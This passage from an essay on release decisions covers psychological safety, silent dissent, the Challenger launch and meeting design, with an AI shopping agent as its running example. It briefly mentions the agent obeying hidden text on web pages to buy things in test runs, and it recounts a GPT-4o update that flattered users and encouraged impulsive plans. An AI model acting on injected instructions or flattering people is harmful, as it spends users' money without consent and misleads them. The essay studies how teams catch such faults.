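| Learning behaviour, rated by the team | 0.80 |
| Learning behaviour, rated by outside managers | 0.60 |
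| Performance, rated by the team | 0.72 |
| Performance, rated by outside managers | 0.47 |
| Coaching by the team's leader | 0.63 |

People who like their team tend to rate it highly on everything, which probably explains some of the gap between the teams' ratings and the outsiders'. But outsiders see less of what a team does, which would also lower the correlations based on their ratings. The relationship is fairly strong either way.

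Edmondson's survey results provide little evidence about how leaders should react to bad news. Her three statements about coaching covered whether the leader called meetings about progress, was available to discuss problems and was generally around. When she analyzed coaching together with the company's support for the team, such as information and training, the effect of coaching narrowly missed statistical significance.

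In her interviews, a member of one struggling team said its leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well". People on another team tried to work out what the leader wanted to hear before they said what they thought. By contrast, members of a team that stained furniture parts remembered blaming one another under a previous leader, but now thanked colleagues further down the line who pointed out drips.

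When members of the staining team were unsure about a part, they also asked someone outside the team whether anything was wrong with it, without mentioning what worried them. Ruth could do the same with the test logs and get an opinion that her own worry hadn't influenced.

### Leaders who invite and credit other people's views

Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, studied leader inclusiveness, which is closer to a founder's behaviour. They defined it as words and deeds by leaders that invite and appreciate others' contributions. They surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns in the United States and Canada, where physicians led teams that included nurses and respiratory therapists.

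Physicians felt the most psychologically safe, followed by nurses and then therapists. In units with more inclusive leaders, nurses and therapists felt safer, and the gap between them and physicians was smaller. Differences in inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the variation in psychological safety between units. *Linking leader inclusiveness to work unit performance*, a study at a large hospital, also found that inclusiveness and psychological safety were associated, especially in low-performing units.

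Nembhard and Edmondson excluded physicians' ratings of their own inclusiveness from their analysis, because leaders may consider themselves inclusive when nobody else does. For the same reason, a founder's belief that "people here tell me anything" is poor evidence that they do.

They also argue that leaders need to both invite opinions and appreciate them, because staff who have never been asked will assume that nobody wants their opinion, and those who get a cold answer the first time won't offer another. This is plausible, but the researchers can't confirm it from their data because they averaged three statements about encouraging, asking and valuing staff into a single score. Fewer than half of the staff they contacted replied. Like the furniture study, this one also surveyed people only once, so the influence may run the other way, with teams that speak up freely making their leaders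 more welcoming.

### Experiments that changed how leaders behaved

To rule that out, researchers have to randomly assign how a leader behaves. Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues did this with 55 medical students in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014). They used a surgical simulator to teach the students to burn tissue before cutting it, then had each student assist a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube.

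With 28 of the students, the surgeon followed an encouraging script that included "Your opinion is important." With the other 27, he used a discouraging one: "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operations were otherwise identical. In each one, he told the student to cut without burning first. The researchers counted students as speaking up if they questioned the instruction and did not cut.

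Among the encouraged students, 23 (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 (30%) of the discouraged ones. With so few students, the true difference could be from about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even 30 points would be a large effect for a few sentences to have. The two groups didn't differ significantly in personality, training or sex.

No group had a neutral surgeon, so the encouraging script may have helped, or the discouraging one may have caused the whole difference. Every student faced a wrong instruction, so the experiment can't show whether encouragement would also make people question correct ones. The students had just learned to recognise the mistake, and spotting it was much easier than judging whether a shopping agent fails too often to release. Each student was also alone with the surgeon, so nobody could misread the silence of colleagues, as Ruth did.

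Results from simulated operations also depend on how convincing the authority is. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the staff running the study wondered afterwards whether students had found it easier to object because the actors playing doctors were not forceful enough. But in *Facing hierarchy*, trainee doctors felt the hierarchy strongly when a supervisor endorsed a wrong decision, even though the supervisor was a more senior trainee whom they knew. One of them reasoned that the supervisor had the clinical experience. Engineers can defer to a founder for the same reason, without being afraid.

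The largest field trial covered about 1,000 teams at the drug company Sandoz/Novartis. In autumn 2021, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022, *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*) randomly divided the teams' managers into three groups. Two groups received emails asking them to hold weekly one-to-one meetings with each team member for six weeks, along with a page of advice. One group was advised to ask about the person's needs and aspirations, and the other to remove obstacles to the person's work. The third group learned only that the company was studying meeting habits.

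Team members rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the team valued different perspectives and that they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues. The average rating started at about 83. Meetings about people's needs raised it by 1.8 points more than in the third group, or 0.16 standard deviations. Meetings about obstacles raised it by 0.8 points, which could be chance.

| Teams' psychological safety at the start | Effect of meetings about needs | Effect of meetings about obstacles |
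|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +4.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Middle third | +2.4 points | +3.0 points |
| Highest third | −0.7 points | −1.2 points |

The figures for the highest third are too uncertain to show that the meetings did any harm, and those teams already scored above 90. In any other team, a manager who barely knows what matters to its members should perhaps start by learning that, and discuss obstacles once they trust each other more. In a 2025 revision, Castro and colleagues report that the programme worked particularly well in mostly male teams and for junior leaders, which would describe quite a few AI start-ups.

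The average gain of 1.8 points is small, but it also took little effort. Some managers may have ignored the emails, and calendar data from a subset of teams suggest that those told to discuss needs added less than half a meeting per person a month. A founder who actually changed their behavior might achieve more. But the analysis covered only the teams with at least five replies both before and after, about half of the total, and nobody measured whether people raised more problems.

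A third question in the trial is the most relevant to a launch meeting. Employees rated whether they felt free to speak their minds without fear of negative consequences, and neither kind of meeting detectably changed their ratings. The question was part of a survey about the whole company, so employees may have been thinking about managers far above their own. In a company of nine, the team is the whole company, so it is hard to know which result would apply.

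One-to-one meetings are also private. *Managing Culture* (Fernández Castro, 2025) describes a trial of a public gesture at a large bank in Uganda. Bankers and their supervisors rated which colleagues helped most. In a random half of 78 branches, managers then recognised the top fifth at a branch meeting. Two months later, bankers in those branches were 21% more likely to contribute expertise when asked, and the increase was no smaller among those who had not been recognised.

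The award seems to have changed what people thought others wanted from them rather than how much they enjoyed helping. When bankers believed nobody would know whether they had contributed, 44% contributed in branches with awards and 43% in the others. When they believed top management would know, contributions were 30% higher in the branches with awards.

A founder who publicly thanks an objector may teach onlookers a similar lesson. But objecting to a launch, unlike helping a colleague, may annoy the founder. The bankers' concern for appearances also suggests that if a founder praises objections too lavishly, some people may object for show.

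Two other trials are under way or recently finished, but neither seems to have published results yet. The AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, lists a trial, due to end in April 2026, on whether supervisors in a large bank block ideas from front-line staff. *Encouraging employees to submit ideas* (Klein, 2025) describes a plan to test whether reassuring wording on an online form brings in more ideas at a medium-sized German company.

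### What a founder can do

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Five Ways Leaders Can Get People to Speak Up* criticizes the common advice to help people "feel safe" because it gives leaders nothing specific to do. The experiments support a few habits, though none tested these habits on founders.

Asking for a specific doubt helps. "Is there anything else?" leaves Ruth to decide whether mentioning the test is worth everyone's time. "What's the likeliest way for the agent to waste a customer's money in its first week?" assumes there is one, so answering it isn't disloyal. Explaining why a particular person's answer matters also helps. *The Role of Psychological Safety* (2023) describes how Julie Morath, a hospital executive, had people invited to join a safety effort with a personal explanation of why she wanted their perspective. Ruth's founder could say to the engineer who ran the test, "You've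 watched it fail and I haven't."

Morath also introduced confidential, "blameless" reports of risks and failures. Once people felt safe enough to talk, she led as many as 18 focus groups. A founder with a frightened team could likewise collect doubts privately before expecting anyone to voice them in a meeting.

When someone does object in a meeting, the founder should answer before it ends. Suppose Ruth speaks up after all and says, "Hidden text made the agent buy things in three of our 150 test runs. I'd wait two weeks."

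The founder sighs and says, "We can't fix every edge case before launch. Is anyone else worried?" Nobody answers, and the founder moves on to the press release.

This founder has not been especially rude, and even asked for other opinions. But the other eight people have learned that the founder will treat a measured fault as an edge case and sigh at whoever points it out. They have also wrongly concluded that nobody else shares Ruth's doubt. The next person with a doubt will expect objecting to do them more harm, achieve less and attract less support.

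Now suppose the founder says, "Which three? I haven't read those." Ruth says all three runs involved pages with customer reviews. The founder replies, "Thanks, I'd missed that. Tom, can you rerun those pages tonight with a low spending cap? I'll decide at ten tomorrow and write down why." In the morning, the founder keeps the cap and launches the agent without the delay.

Ruth didn't get her two weeks, and launching may still be a mistake. But the other eight have seen the founder admit to not having read something, ask a question and change the product because of the answer. If the founder had said all this to Ruth in private, only she would have learned it. (When someone raises a doubt in private, the founder should ask before naming them.)

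Writing down the founder's reason matters because people forget it, and some weren't in the room to hear it. A shared page with the date, the doubt, the founder's answer and what changed is enough. Sometimes the entry for what changed will be "nothing, because the tester couldn't reproduce the problem". Over a year, people who think objecting is futile can use the page to check whether they're right. A page that lists 14 doubts and no changes would also be awkward for the founder.

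The hardest habit for a founder is never letting the first person to object suffer for it. Dismissal is the obvious penalty. OceanGate, whose Titan submersible imploded in 2023, had dismissed a senior employee who raised safety concerns. But people also learn from smaller penalties. If Ruth has to spend her weekend fixing the fault because she found it, everyone else learns to find fewer faults. A joke about her at the next meeting or a dull project the month after has the same effect.

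The founder may have good reasons for giving Ruth the dull project, but her colleagues can't see them. For some months after an objection, a founder should consider how any bad news for the objector will look, and explain it to her directly. The founder can still dismiss her, but needs reasons that would convince somebody who suspected retaliation.

### Doubts about the evidence and about sincerity

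Much of this research consists of people's opinions of their own teams, collected at one time. The State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered* summarises a 2017 meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues. Most of the expected relationships in that analysis were statistically significant, but many were only moderate. Castro and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no causal evidence from real workplaces.

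In the surgeon experiment, the surgeon's words had a huge effect on what students did within minutes, while in the drug company trial, managers' meetings had a small effect on what employees reported weeks later. Both results suggest that leaders matter, but neither shows that a founder can make a team more candid for years. Training juniors is not an obvious substitute, since Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015) report in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* that a workshop on speaking up did not have the hoped-for effect.

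A leader can also sound open and still decide alone. The encouraging surgeon was reading from a script, and it worked, but his students met him only once and couldn't find out whether he meant it. A founder's team will find out by the second or third launch. If nothing they say ever affects a decision, a warm invitation to speak up may do more harm than no invitation, because people will resent having taken the trouble to do so.

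A founder can decide alone without being insincere, and people can accept this if the founder tells them beforehand and explains the decision afterwards. But listening well doesn't give anyone else the power to stop a release, so a founder can hear every objection and still launch a dangerous product.

### Feeling safe and still misjudging colleagues

Even a sincere founder may not correct a false belief about what colleagues think. After the founder's better reply, Ruth knows that objecting is safe, but she still doesn't know that five colleagues would have waited too. They may have said nothing because the founder seemed to be handling the matter.

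A team can therefore score high on psychological safety and still have pluralistic ignorance. Ruth could give the best possible answer to all seven of Edmondson's statements and still misjudge what her colleagues think of the agent, because none of the statements covers that. The confused students in Miller and McFarland's study had no boss to fear, yet they took one another's silence as a sign of understanding.

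The formula adapted earlier from Gavrilets and colleagues shows how this works. Take a colleague who leans only slightly towards waiting, with an attitude of 0.1. As before, she expects speaking to achieve 0.2, and she puts the team's average attitude at −0.4, in favour of shipping. Even if speaking costs her nothing, its value is

$$0.2 - 0 + 0.1 - 0.4 = -0.1$$

and she keeps quiet. Once she learns that the team's average is really 0.3, the value rises to 0.6. She was never afraid. She just didn't think a mild doubt was worth raising against what looked like everyone else's judgement.

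Feeling safe can make the mistake worse, because people who believe anyone would speak up take silence as stronger evidence that nobody has doubts. Suppose Ruth again gives each colleague a 50% chance of having doubts, and assumes that doubters speak as often as the encouraged medical students did, 82% of the time. After a silent meeting, she would expect 1.2 doubters among the other eight. If doubters on her team really speak only 30% of the time, like the discouraged students, the expected number is 3.3.

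A team's average score for psychological safety can be high even if a couple of members are afraid to speak up. In Edmondson's study, about 39% of the variation in psychological safety was between teams, and the rest was within them. If seven people on a team of nine score 6.5 and two score 2.5, the team averages 5.6, above the 5.25 average for her 51 teams. The seven who feel safe will probably mistake the other two's silence for agreement.

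Making it safer to speak helps when at least one person has a strong doubt. In the first section's example, a doubter with an attitude of 0.5 stayed silent when the penalty for speaking was 0.5. If the founder's conduct lowers that penalty to 0.2, the value of speaking rises from −0.2 to 0.1. She then speaks even though she still thinks she is outnumbered, and her colleagues have an ally. A team whose doubts are all mild may have nobody who will speak first, even if its founder is kind.

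Such a team needs the poll more than further reassurance, and its members will probably answer honestly. A founder who already surveys the team about psychological safety could add the poll's two questions to the same form. Edmondson, Nembhard and Castro didn't ask their teams similar questions, so nobody knows how often people who feel safe with their colleagues are wrong about what those colleagues think.

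## Running the meeting that decides a release

A team with a patient founder and an accurate poll still has to meet and decide, and how it runs the meeting affects which doubts come up and how much they count. The best-documented meeting of this kind took place by telephone in 1986.

### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed whether it would be too cold to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. The launch went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts. The fullest record is in the report and hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, or Rogers Commission. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997) summarised her study of the original documents in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, and her findings differ from the Commission's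 in places.

Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's booster rockets and sealed their joints with rubber O-rings. Its engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly and let hot gas through. They expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. On the coldest previous flight, at 53°F (12°C), more soot had got past the rings than on any other, so they recommended not launching below that temperature.

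NASA's managers were unhappy with Thiokol's advice not to launch. George Hardy said he was appalled, but that he wouldn't launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy argued that the data didn't show a clear effect of temperature, and said something about having to wait until April. Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty.

About ten engineers and four senior managers took part in the break. Two of the engineers, Arnold Thompson and Roger Boisjoly, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint, Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, and each stopped when he saw that he wasn't getting through. Thompson reportedly told a colleague, "I couldn't make them listen" (Axios, 2026). Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, said it was time for a management decision. He asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his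 management hat", and Lund changed his mind.

Mason polled only the managers. He told the Commission that he knew the quieter people well enough "to be able to judge their feelings", and that Brian Russell, a program manager, had seemed neutral if anything. But Russell agreed with the recommendation not to launch, and was wondering whether he would have the courage to say no if someone asked him.

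When the line reopened, Thiokol recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz of NASA asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

Even doubters who spoke could sound like supporters. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, opposed the launch. But by Mulloy's account, McDonald's only comment on the line before the break was to ask his colleagues to consider Hardy's point about the backup seal. Hardy took the comment as an argument for launching. During the break, McDonald argued hard for a delay, but the line was muted and only the few people in the room with him could hear.

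### Why the doubters went quiet

Very little of the silence in Utah was pluralistic ignorance. Russell testified, "I didn't think I would be alone", and he had good reason to think so, since he had heard the engineers' case that evening. He said he kept quiet because Boisjoly and Thompson were already making the argument as well as anyone could, and because the decision then belonged to the vice-presidents, who didn't ask him.

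Russell was harder on himself forty years later, saying in the Daily Herald's *40 years later, a new look at lessons from the Challenger disaster* that he must have been intimidated and would not have dared to challenge the decision once his managers had made it. His biggest regret is not telling NASA that Thiokol wasn't unanimous. His 1986 explanation sounds like futility and the later one like fear, but both depend on his managers outranking him. Robert Ebeling, who had called the engineers together that afternoon, didn't confront the managers that night either, and said in 1996 that he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center.

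The false beliefs were mostly about what people at other sites thought. According to Vaughan, the engineers in Utah didn't know that they had support elsewhere. During the break, people at the other two sites expected a cancellation, and the top decision-maker from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center was listing the people he would have to call to stop the launch. When nobody objected after the break, people at those two sites assumed that the engineers in Utah had changed their minds. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard the next morning that everyone agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers were against launching.

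This looks a lot like pluralistic ignorance, but nobody knows whether most of the 34 had doubts. Vaughan found that some engineers were in favour of launching and that the Commission called only opponents to testify. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had said a word in favour. Both accounts could be true, since people who agreed with the managers had even less reason to speak than Russell did. People may also have remembered stronger doubts than they had at the time. Russell said in 1986 that he had seen an increased risk but not "a dangerous concern".

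The doubters stopped talking in large part because of rank, and false beliefs led many others to misread their silence. A poll of all 34 might have helped prevent that misreading. Reinartz's question came closest to a poll, but an engineer who voiced doubts in reply would have had to contradict his own vice-president on an open line, in front of the company's biggest customer.

### Who has to prove what

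The other big influence on the meeting was a change in the burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues tried to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and couldn't. He didn't notice the switch until days later. Russell told Michigan Public (2026) that the task was impossible, because "you have to show that it's going to fail".

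When there isn't much data, a release decision can depend entirely on who has the burden of proof. Suppose Ruth's team has agreed that the shopping agent may obey hidden text in at most 1% of test runs, and it does so in three of 150 runs, or 2%. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.7% (a 95% confidence interval). Because that range includes rates both below and above 1%, Ruth would lose if she had to prove that the agent breaks the limit, and the founder would lose if required to prove that it meets the limit.

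Before it runs the test, a team should decide who has to prove what, while nobody knows whom the rule will favour. If the founder has to show that the agent is safe enough, even a perfect score on a small test won't prove it. The agent would need about 300 runs without a failure before the team could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 1%.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway, finished the rollout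 on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The testers spoke up, so this wasn't pluralistic ignorance. Their concern was vague, mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI gave more weight to a set of good numbers. But those numbers did little to address the concern, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to find out whether it flatters them too much.

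OpenAI announced several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight and add tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

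This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include how many testers had concerns or how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If testers find every update slightly off, their unease is weak evidence that a particular one is bad. A small team can use both the feeling and the numbers by asking the uneasy tester for the three worst conversations, writing a test based on them, and running it that afternoon.

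### Who writes, speaks and votes first

Very few of the experiments on how to run a meeting asked people to judge how dangerous something was. Most used hiring decisions, mock trials or made-up management problems, so they are better evidence about how groups share information and opinions than about whether a team will spot an unsafe release.

Asch's students made far fewer errors when they could write their answers privately, which is the main experimental reason for asking for written judgements before a discussion. A written judgement, such as "wait" on a form, is also harder to misunderstand than a spoken one. After a shorter call about the cold earlier on the day of the Challenger teleconference, Judson Lovingood of NASA thought that Thiokol wanted a delay. Reinartz, who was on the same call, thought that Thiokol was only raising questions.

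A 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers gives some support to the usual advice that the leader should speak last. She trained some group leaders to announce their own solution early and others to hold back and encourage discussion. Groups whose leaders held back proposed more solutions and used more of the facts they had been given. But those leaders also invited other views, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from waiting to speak. The task was a fictional management problem, and the leaders were students with no power over anyone's salary. A founder's opinion probably carries more weight than theirs did, so it is more important for a founder to wait.

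Ruth's colleagues already know that the founder wants to launch, but if the founder speaks last, the others don't have to begin by contradicting the boss.

Speaking order matters among the rest of the team too. James Davis and colleagues (1988) had mock jurors vote one after another and found that a run of identical early votes could sway people who voted later. The most junior people should therefore speak early when a team goes round the table, and if the team votes, everyone should do so at the same time.

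Open votes let colleagues ask a doubter what she knows, but they also put pressure on her. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which had a powerful chair, learned that the public would eventually be able to read transcripts of their meetings. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that committee members then became less willing to voice disagreement. The members were worried about outside readers rather than a boss, but the finding suggests that a detailed record of who said what can discourage dissent.

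The best compromise is probably to vote in secret and discuss reasons openly. The minutes can list each reason without a name, but the team should offer to name anyone who wants credit, because some people will be glad after a bad release that their names were recorded.

### Facts that only one person knows

Counting opinions isn't much use if the important fact never comes up. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers split his good points among the members, so that each saw only a few of them, fewer than a quarter chose him. Each group still had all the information between its members, but they mostly talked about the facts they already had in common.

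Facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up in a meeting, partly because more people can mention them. If each of nine people has a 20% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows, a fact they all know has an 87% chance of coming up, while a fact only Ruth knows has a 20% chance. People then tend to repeat the shared facts, which makes those facts seem more important. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod's 2012 review of 65 studies found that groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information.

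The Challenger engineers had a version of this problem before the call began. They were so rushed that they divided up the charts and never looked them over together, and Vaughan notes that some people wrote the final recommendation without seeing the data charts. People at the other two sites had potentially useful information but didn't think it was their place to speak.

Disagreement helps bring out scattered facts. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision in which, again, no member alone could identify the best of four candidates. Groups whose members all first preferred the same wrong candidate almost never found the best one. Groups that started out divided found the best one much more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong. People who disagree have to explain themselves, and they bring up more of what they know. So a founder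 needn't be too disappointed by a split poll, since it may be the team's best chance of learning something new.

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people made worse decisions when they learned one another's preferences at the start, because they then paid less attention to the information. If that applies to release meetings, a team that opens by announcing that six people want to wait may spend the hour discussing those six people instead of the test. But if the team never announces the number, each of the six will still think she is alone. The team can avoid both problems by collecting the votes first, going through the facts, and only then showing the totals.

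### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

When nobody on the team objects, a founder might appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whatever she thinks of it. The technique has some value. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments, mostly on business problems, found that it led to better decisions than simply taking an expert's advice.

A devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who sincerely disagrees. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with people playing devil's advocate under three sets of instructions. Groups that heard the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups that heard any of the devil's advocates. In another paper that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. These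 experiments measured the ideas people came up with, not their judgement of a risk.

Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) got a similar result with 201 employees and managers, a more relevant sample for a company than students. Participants worked in groups of three and chose what further information to read before making a decision. Groups whose members all agreed at the start mostly picked articles that supported their view. Including someone who really disagreed reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

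Appointing a devil's advocate has another drawback for a team like Ruth's. If the founder gives Ruth the role and she argues sincerely for a delay, her colleagues will think she is performing. The other five doubters won't learn that she agrees with them, so they won't gain an ally. The role may make it easier for her to speak, because she can always say she was only playing a part, but everyone else can discount her argument for the same reason.

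If the poll shows that several people have doubts, the team needs one of them to explain why and doesn't need a devil's advocate. If the poll shows no doubts, an engineer from outside the company who has read the test results and can speak freely would be better than a colleague pretending to be worried.

### Imagining that the release has already failed

The premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, is a way to get objections from everyone without making anyone act out a role. Before starting a project, the team imagines that the project has failed badly. Each person privately writes down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them aloud.

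In a 2007 article for Harvard Business Review, Klein described a project to supply software to military planners. One member who had said nothing during a long opening meeting pointed out in the premortem that one of the algorithms would take hours on the laptops people used in the field, when they needed quick results. It turned out that the developers already had a faster method but had been reluctant to mention it.

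In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, people gave more reasons for an outcome, and more specific ones, when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as merely possible. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. A founder therefore doesn't need to ask the team to imagine looking back from the future, but should present the failure as certain, asking "it failed; why?" rather than "could it fail?" Klein and many others usually cite the experiment as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but the experiment didn't measure whether the reasons were correct.

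Another test of the premortem involved judging a risk. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked students to evaluate a university's plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or simply criticising it. Less confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the study couldn't show whether a premortem lowers confidence more in bad plans than in good ones.

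In a premortem, everyone has to name something that could go wrong, so Ruth can bring up the hidden text without seeming disloyal. But because even the most enthusiastic person in the room names something, the list doesn't show who would delay the launch, and the team needs a vote to find out.

### An AI agent that collects feedback on meetings

Software could do some of this work. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, tested an AI agent called Emily. After a video meeting, Emily privately asks each person for feedback. Before the next meeting, it passes on the feedback people have approved, without naming them. It also asks each person to set a goal, such as letting others speak more, and to remember a time when they failed to meet it.

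In the laboratory, 28 people in seven groups of friends or colleagues held two meetings to work on a murder mystery and a shipwreck exercise, the second after coaching from Emily. They rated the second meeting better on four of five measures. Their speaking times also became more equal, but that difference could be due to chance. The coached meeting always came second, so the groups may have got better at working together through practice alone.

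Emily did much worse at a consulting firm of about 60 people. Only four of the ten participants gave any feedback, compared with 20 of the 28 in the laboratory. Three of the four offered only praise, and one made a substantive criticism.

Participants said they resisted partly because they were rushing between meetings, and one said that after a point "you just want to get into the meeting". Emily's questions about inclusion also seemed out of place after a quick chat about the day's work. People wanted to explain criticism face to face, see how the other person took it, and know whether an anonymous critic was worth listening to. Junior staff saw the point of an intermediary more readily than senior staff, who worried that people would never learn to give criticism directly.

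Another reason may have been that most of the firm's meetings had only two people, so nobody could be anonymous. In a founder-led team, the senior staff's attitude is a bigger obstacle, since the person who least needs such a tool decides whether to use it.

Houtti and colleagues studied how people behave in meetings, not whether they admit to doubts about a product. Still, a team can avoid some of the same problems in a release meeting by asking one question about one decision and setting aside time for people to answer it during the meeting instead of afterwards.

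### A one-hour agenda for nine people

The day before the meeting, someone sends round two pages with the test results, the limit the product must meet and the rules for delaying the release. The founder should agree to the limit and the rules before anyone sees the results. Someone other than the founder runs the meeting, and an outside collector counts the votes.

| Minutes | What happens | Who speaks | What people write down |
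|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The chair reads out the question, the limit and the rules for a delay | The chair | Nothing yet |
| 5–13 | Everyone rereads the results in silence and votes | Nobody | Privately: "release", "wait" or "I haven't read enough", and a guess at how many colleagues chose "wait". On a card: one fact the others may not know |
| 13–27 | Facts only, about 90 seconds each | Whoever ran the test, then the most junior to the most senior, with the founder last | The chair lists the facts |
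| 27–37 | "It's three months from now and we've had to withdraw the agent. Why?" | After three minutes of writing, everyone reads out one reason, with the founder last | The chair lists the reasons |
| 37–40 | The collector shows everyone the totals and the average guess | The collector | The totals |
| 40–52 | Discussion, starting with the best case for waiting | Anyone, but the founder gives an opinion only in the last two minutes | Any new test the team wants |
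| 52–56 | Second secret vote | Nobody | "Release" or "wait" |
| 56–60 | The result and the decision | The collector, then the founder | The result, the decision and the founder's reasons |

Any one of three results delays the release:

1. The product misses the limit, or the team hasn't finished the tests needed to check it.
2. Three or more people say in the first vote that they haven't read enough. They read the results, and the team meets again the next day.
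3. Four or more of the nine choose "wait" in the second vote. The chair then writes down what would have to change, who will do it, and when the team will vote again.

If one to three people choose "wait", the founder can still release the product but has to answer each listed reason in writing. The collector reports very low and very high totals as ranges, as in the earlier poll, so the founder should also answer the reasons whenever the reported total is "0 to 2".

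The threshold of four votes out of nine is deliberately less than a majority because some doubters will lose their nerve even in a secret vote. Suppose people with doubts choose "wait" 70% of the time and everyone else does so 5% of the time, out of general caution. If six of the nine have doubts, a four-vote rule would delay the release 77% of the time, compared with 47% for a five-vote rule. If only two have doubts, the four-vote rule would cause a delay about 2% of the time. The 70% and 5% figures are guesses, and a team that thinks its members are braver can substitute its own.

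A vote is therefore little help when only one or two people understand the fault. The facts round gives them a chance to convince the others. If they fail, they need something stronger than a vote, such as the authority to stop the release.

Nobody has tested this agenda as a whole, and it takes nine hours of people's time, so it makes sense only for releases that could do real damage. Ruth's meeting might not need the full hour. Three failures in 150 runs is a 2% failure rate, which is above a 1% limit, so under the first rule the team would call off the launch within five minutes. The founder may reply that a low spending cap would make the agent safe enough to release on Thursday. That could well be right, but an agent with a cap is a different product, which the team would need to test and vote on.

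## Giving team members the right to challenge and to stop work

Team members sometimes have doubts when there is no time to vote. Hospitals and airlines have both had disasters in which junior staff saw the danger, hinted at it and then gave way. They responded by giving staff firmer ways to object and, in some cases, the right to act without the senior person's agreement. Nobody seems to have tested these remedies on small AI teams, so the evidence comes from operating theatres and cockpits.

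### The death of Elaine Bromiley

On 29 March 2005 Elaine Bromiley, 37, went into a British clinic for a routine sinus operation. The anaesthetist put her under at 8.35 a.m. but couldn't fit the mask that should have kept her airway open. Four minutes later her blood oxygen saturation had fallen to 40%, well below the critical threshold of 90%.

Elaine Bromiley's husband Martin, an airline pilot, asked the clinic for an independent review that would blame nobody. Harmer (2005), in *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley*, found that two consultant anaesthetists and a consultant surgeon kept trying to put a tube down her throat while her oxygen saturation stayed at or below 40% for about 20 minutes. The guidelines for this emergency called for getting oxygen into her another way, such as cutting into the windpipe, which Harmer thought would have been very easy for that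 team. The doctors "appeared to become oblivious to the passing of time". She died on 11 April. Harmer adds that nobody can be certain she would have lived if they had cut sooner.

The theatre staff had all the necessary equipment ready and, according to the extract in RCEMLearning's *Elaine Bromiley Case*, "all seemed surprised" that the doctors didn't use it. Martin Bromiley, who pieced together a timeline from the review and the inquest, writes in the aviation safety magazine HindSight (2017) that one nurse fetched a tracheostomy set, for cutting into the windpipe, and announced that it was available. The doctors seemed to ignore her. Campbell (2016) adds in *Accidents will happen* that another nurse, shocked by the patient's colour, booked an intensive care bed, but the booking was then cancelled.

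The two articles differ on why this changed nothing. Martin Bromiley thinks the doctors were probably under too much stress to notice the nurse with the set, while Campbell reports that the consultants considered both the set and the bed over-reactions. Either way, the doctors had to work out what the nurses meant. "The tracheostomy set is here" could mean "use it now" or "it's here if you want it". No nurse in any of the accounts says that the patient needed a surgical airway. The inquest heard that the nurses and assistants "didn't know how to broach the subject".

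It's hard to tell whether this was pluralistic ignorance. At least two people acted on the same fear, but the accounts don't cover what each thought the others believed. Rank and not knowing what to say seem to explain most of the silence. The doctors also disagreed about who was in charge, so a nurse who wanted to object had no obvious person to address.

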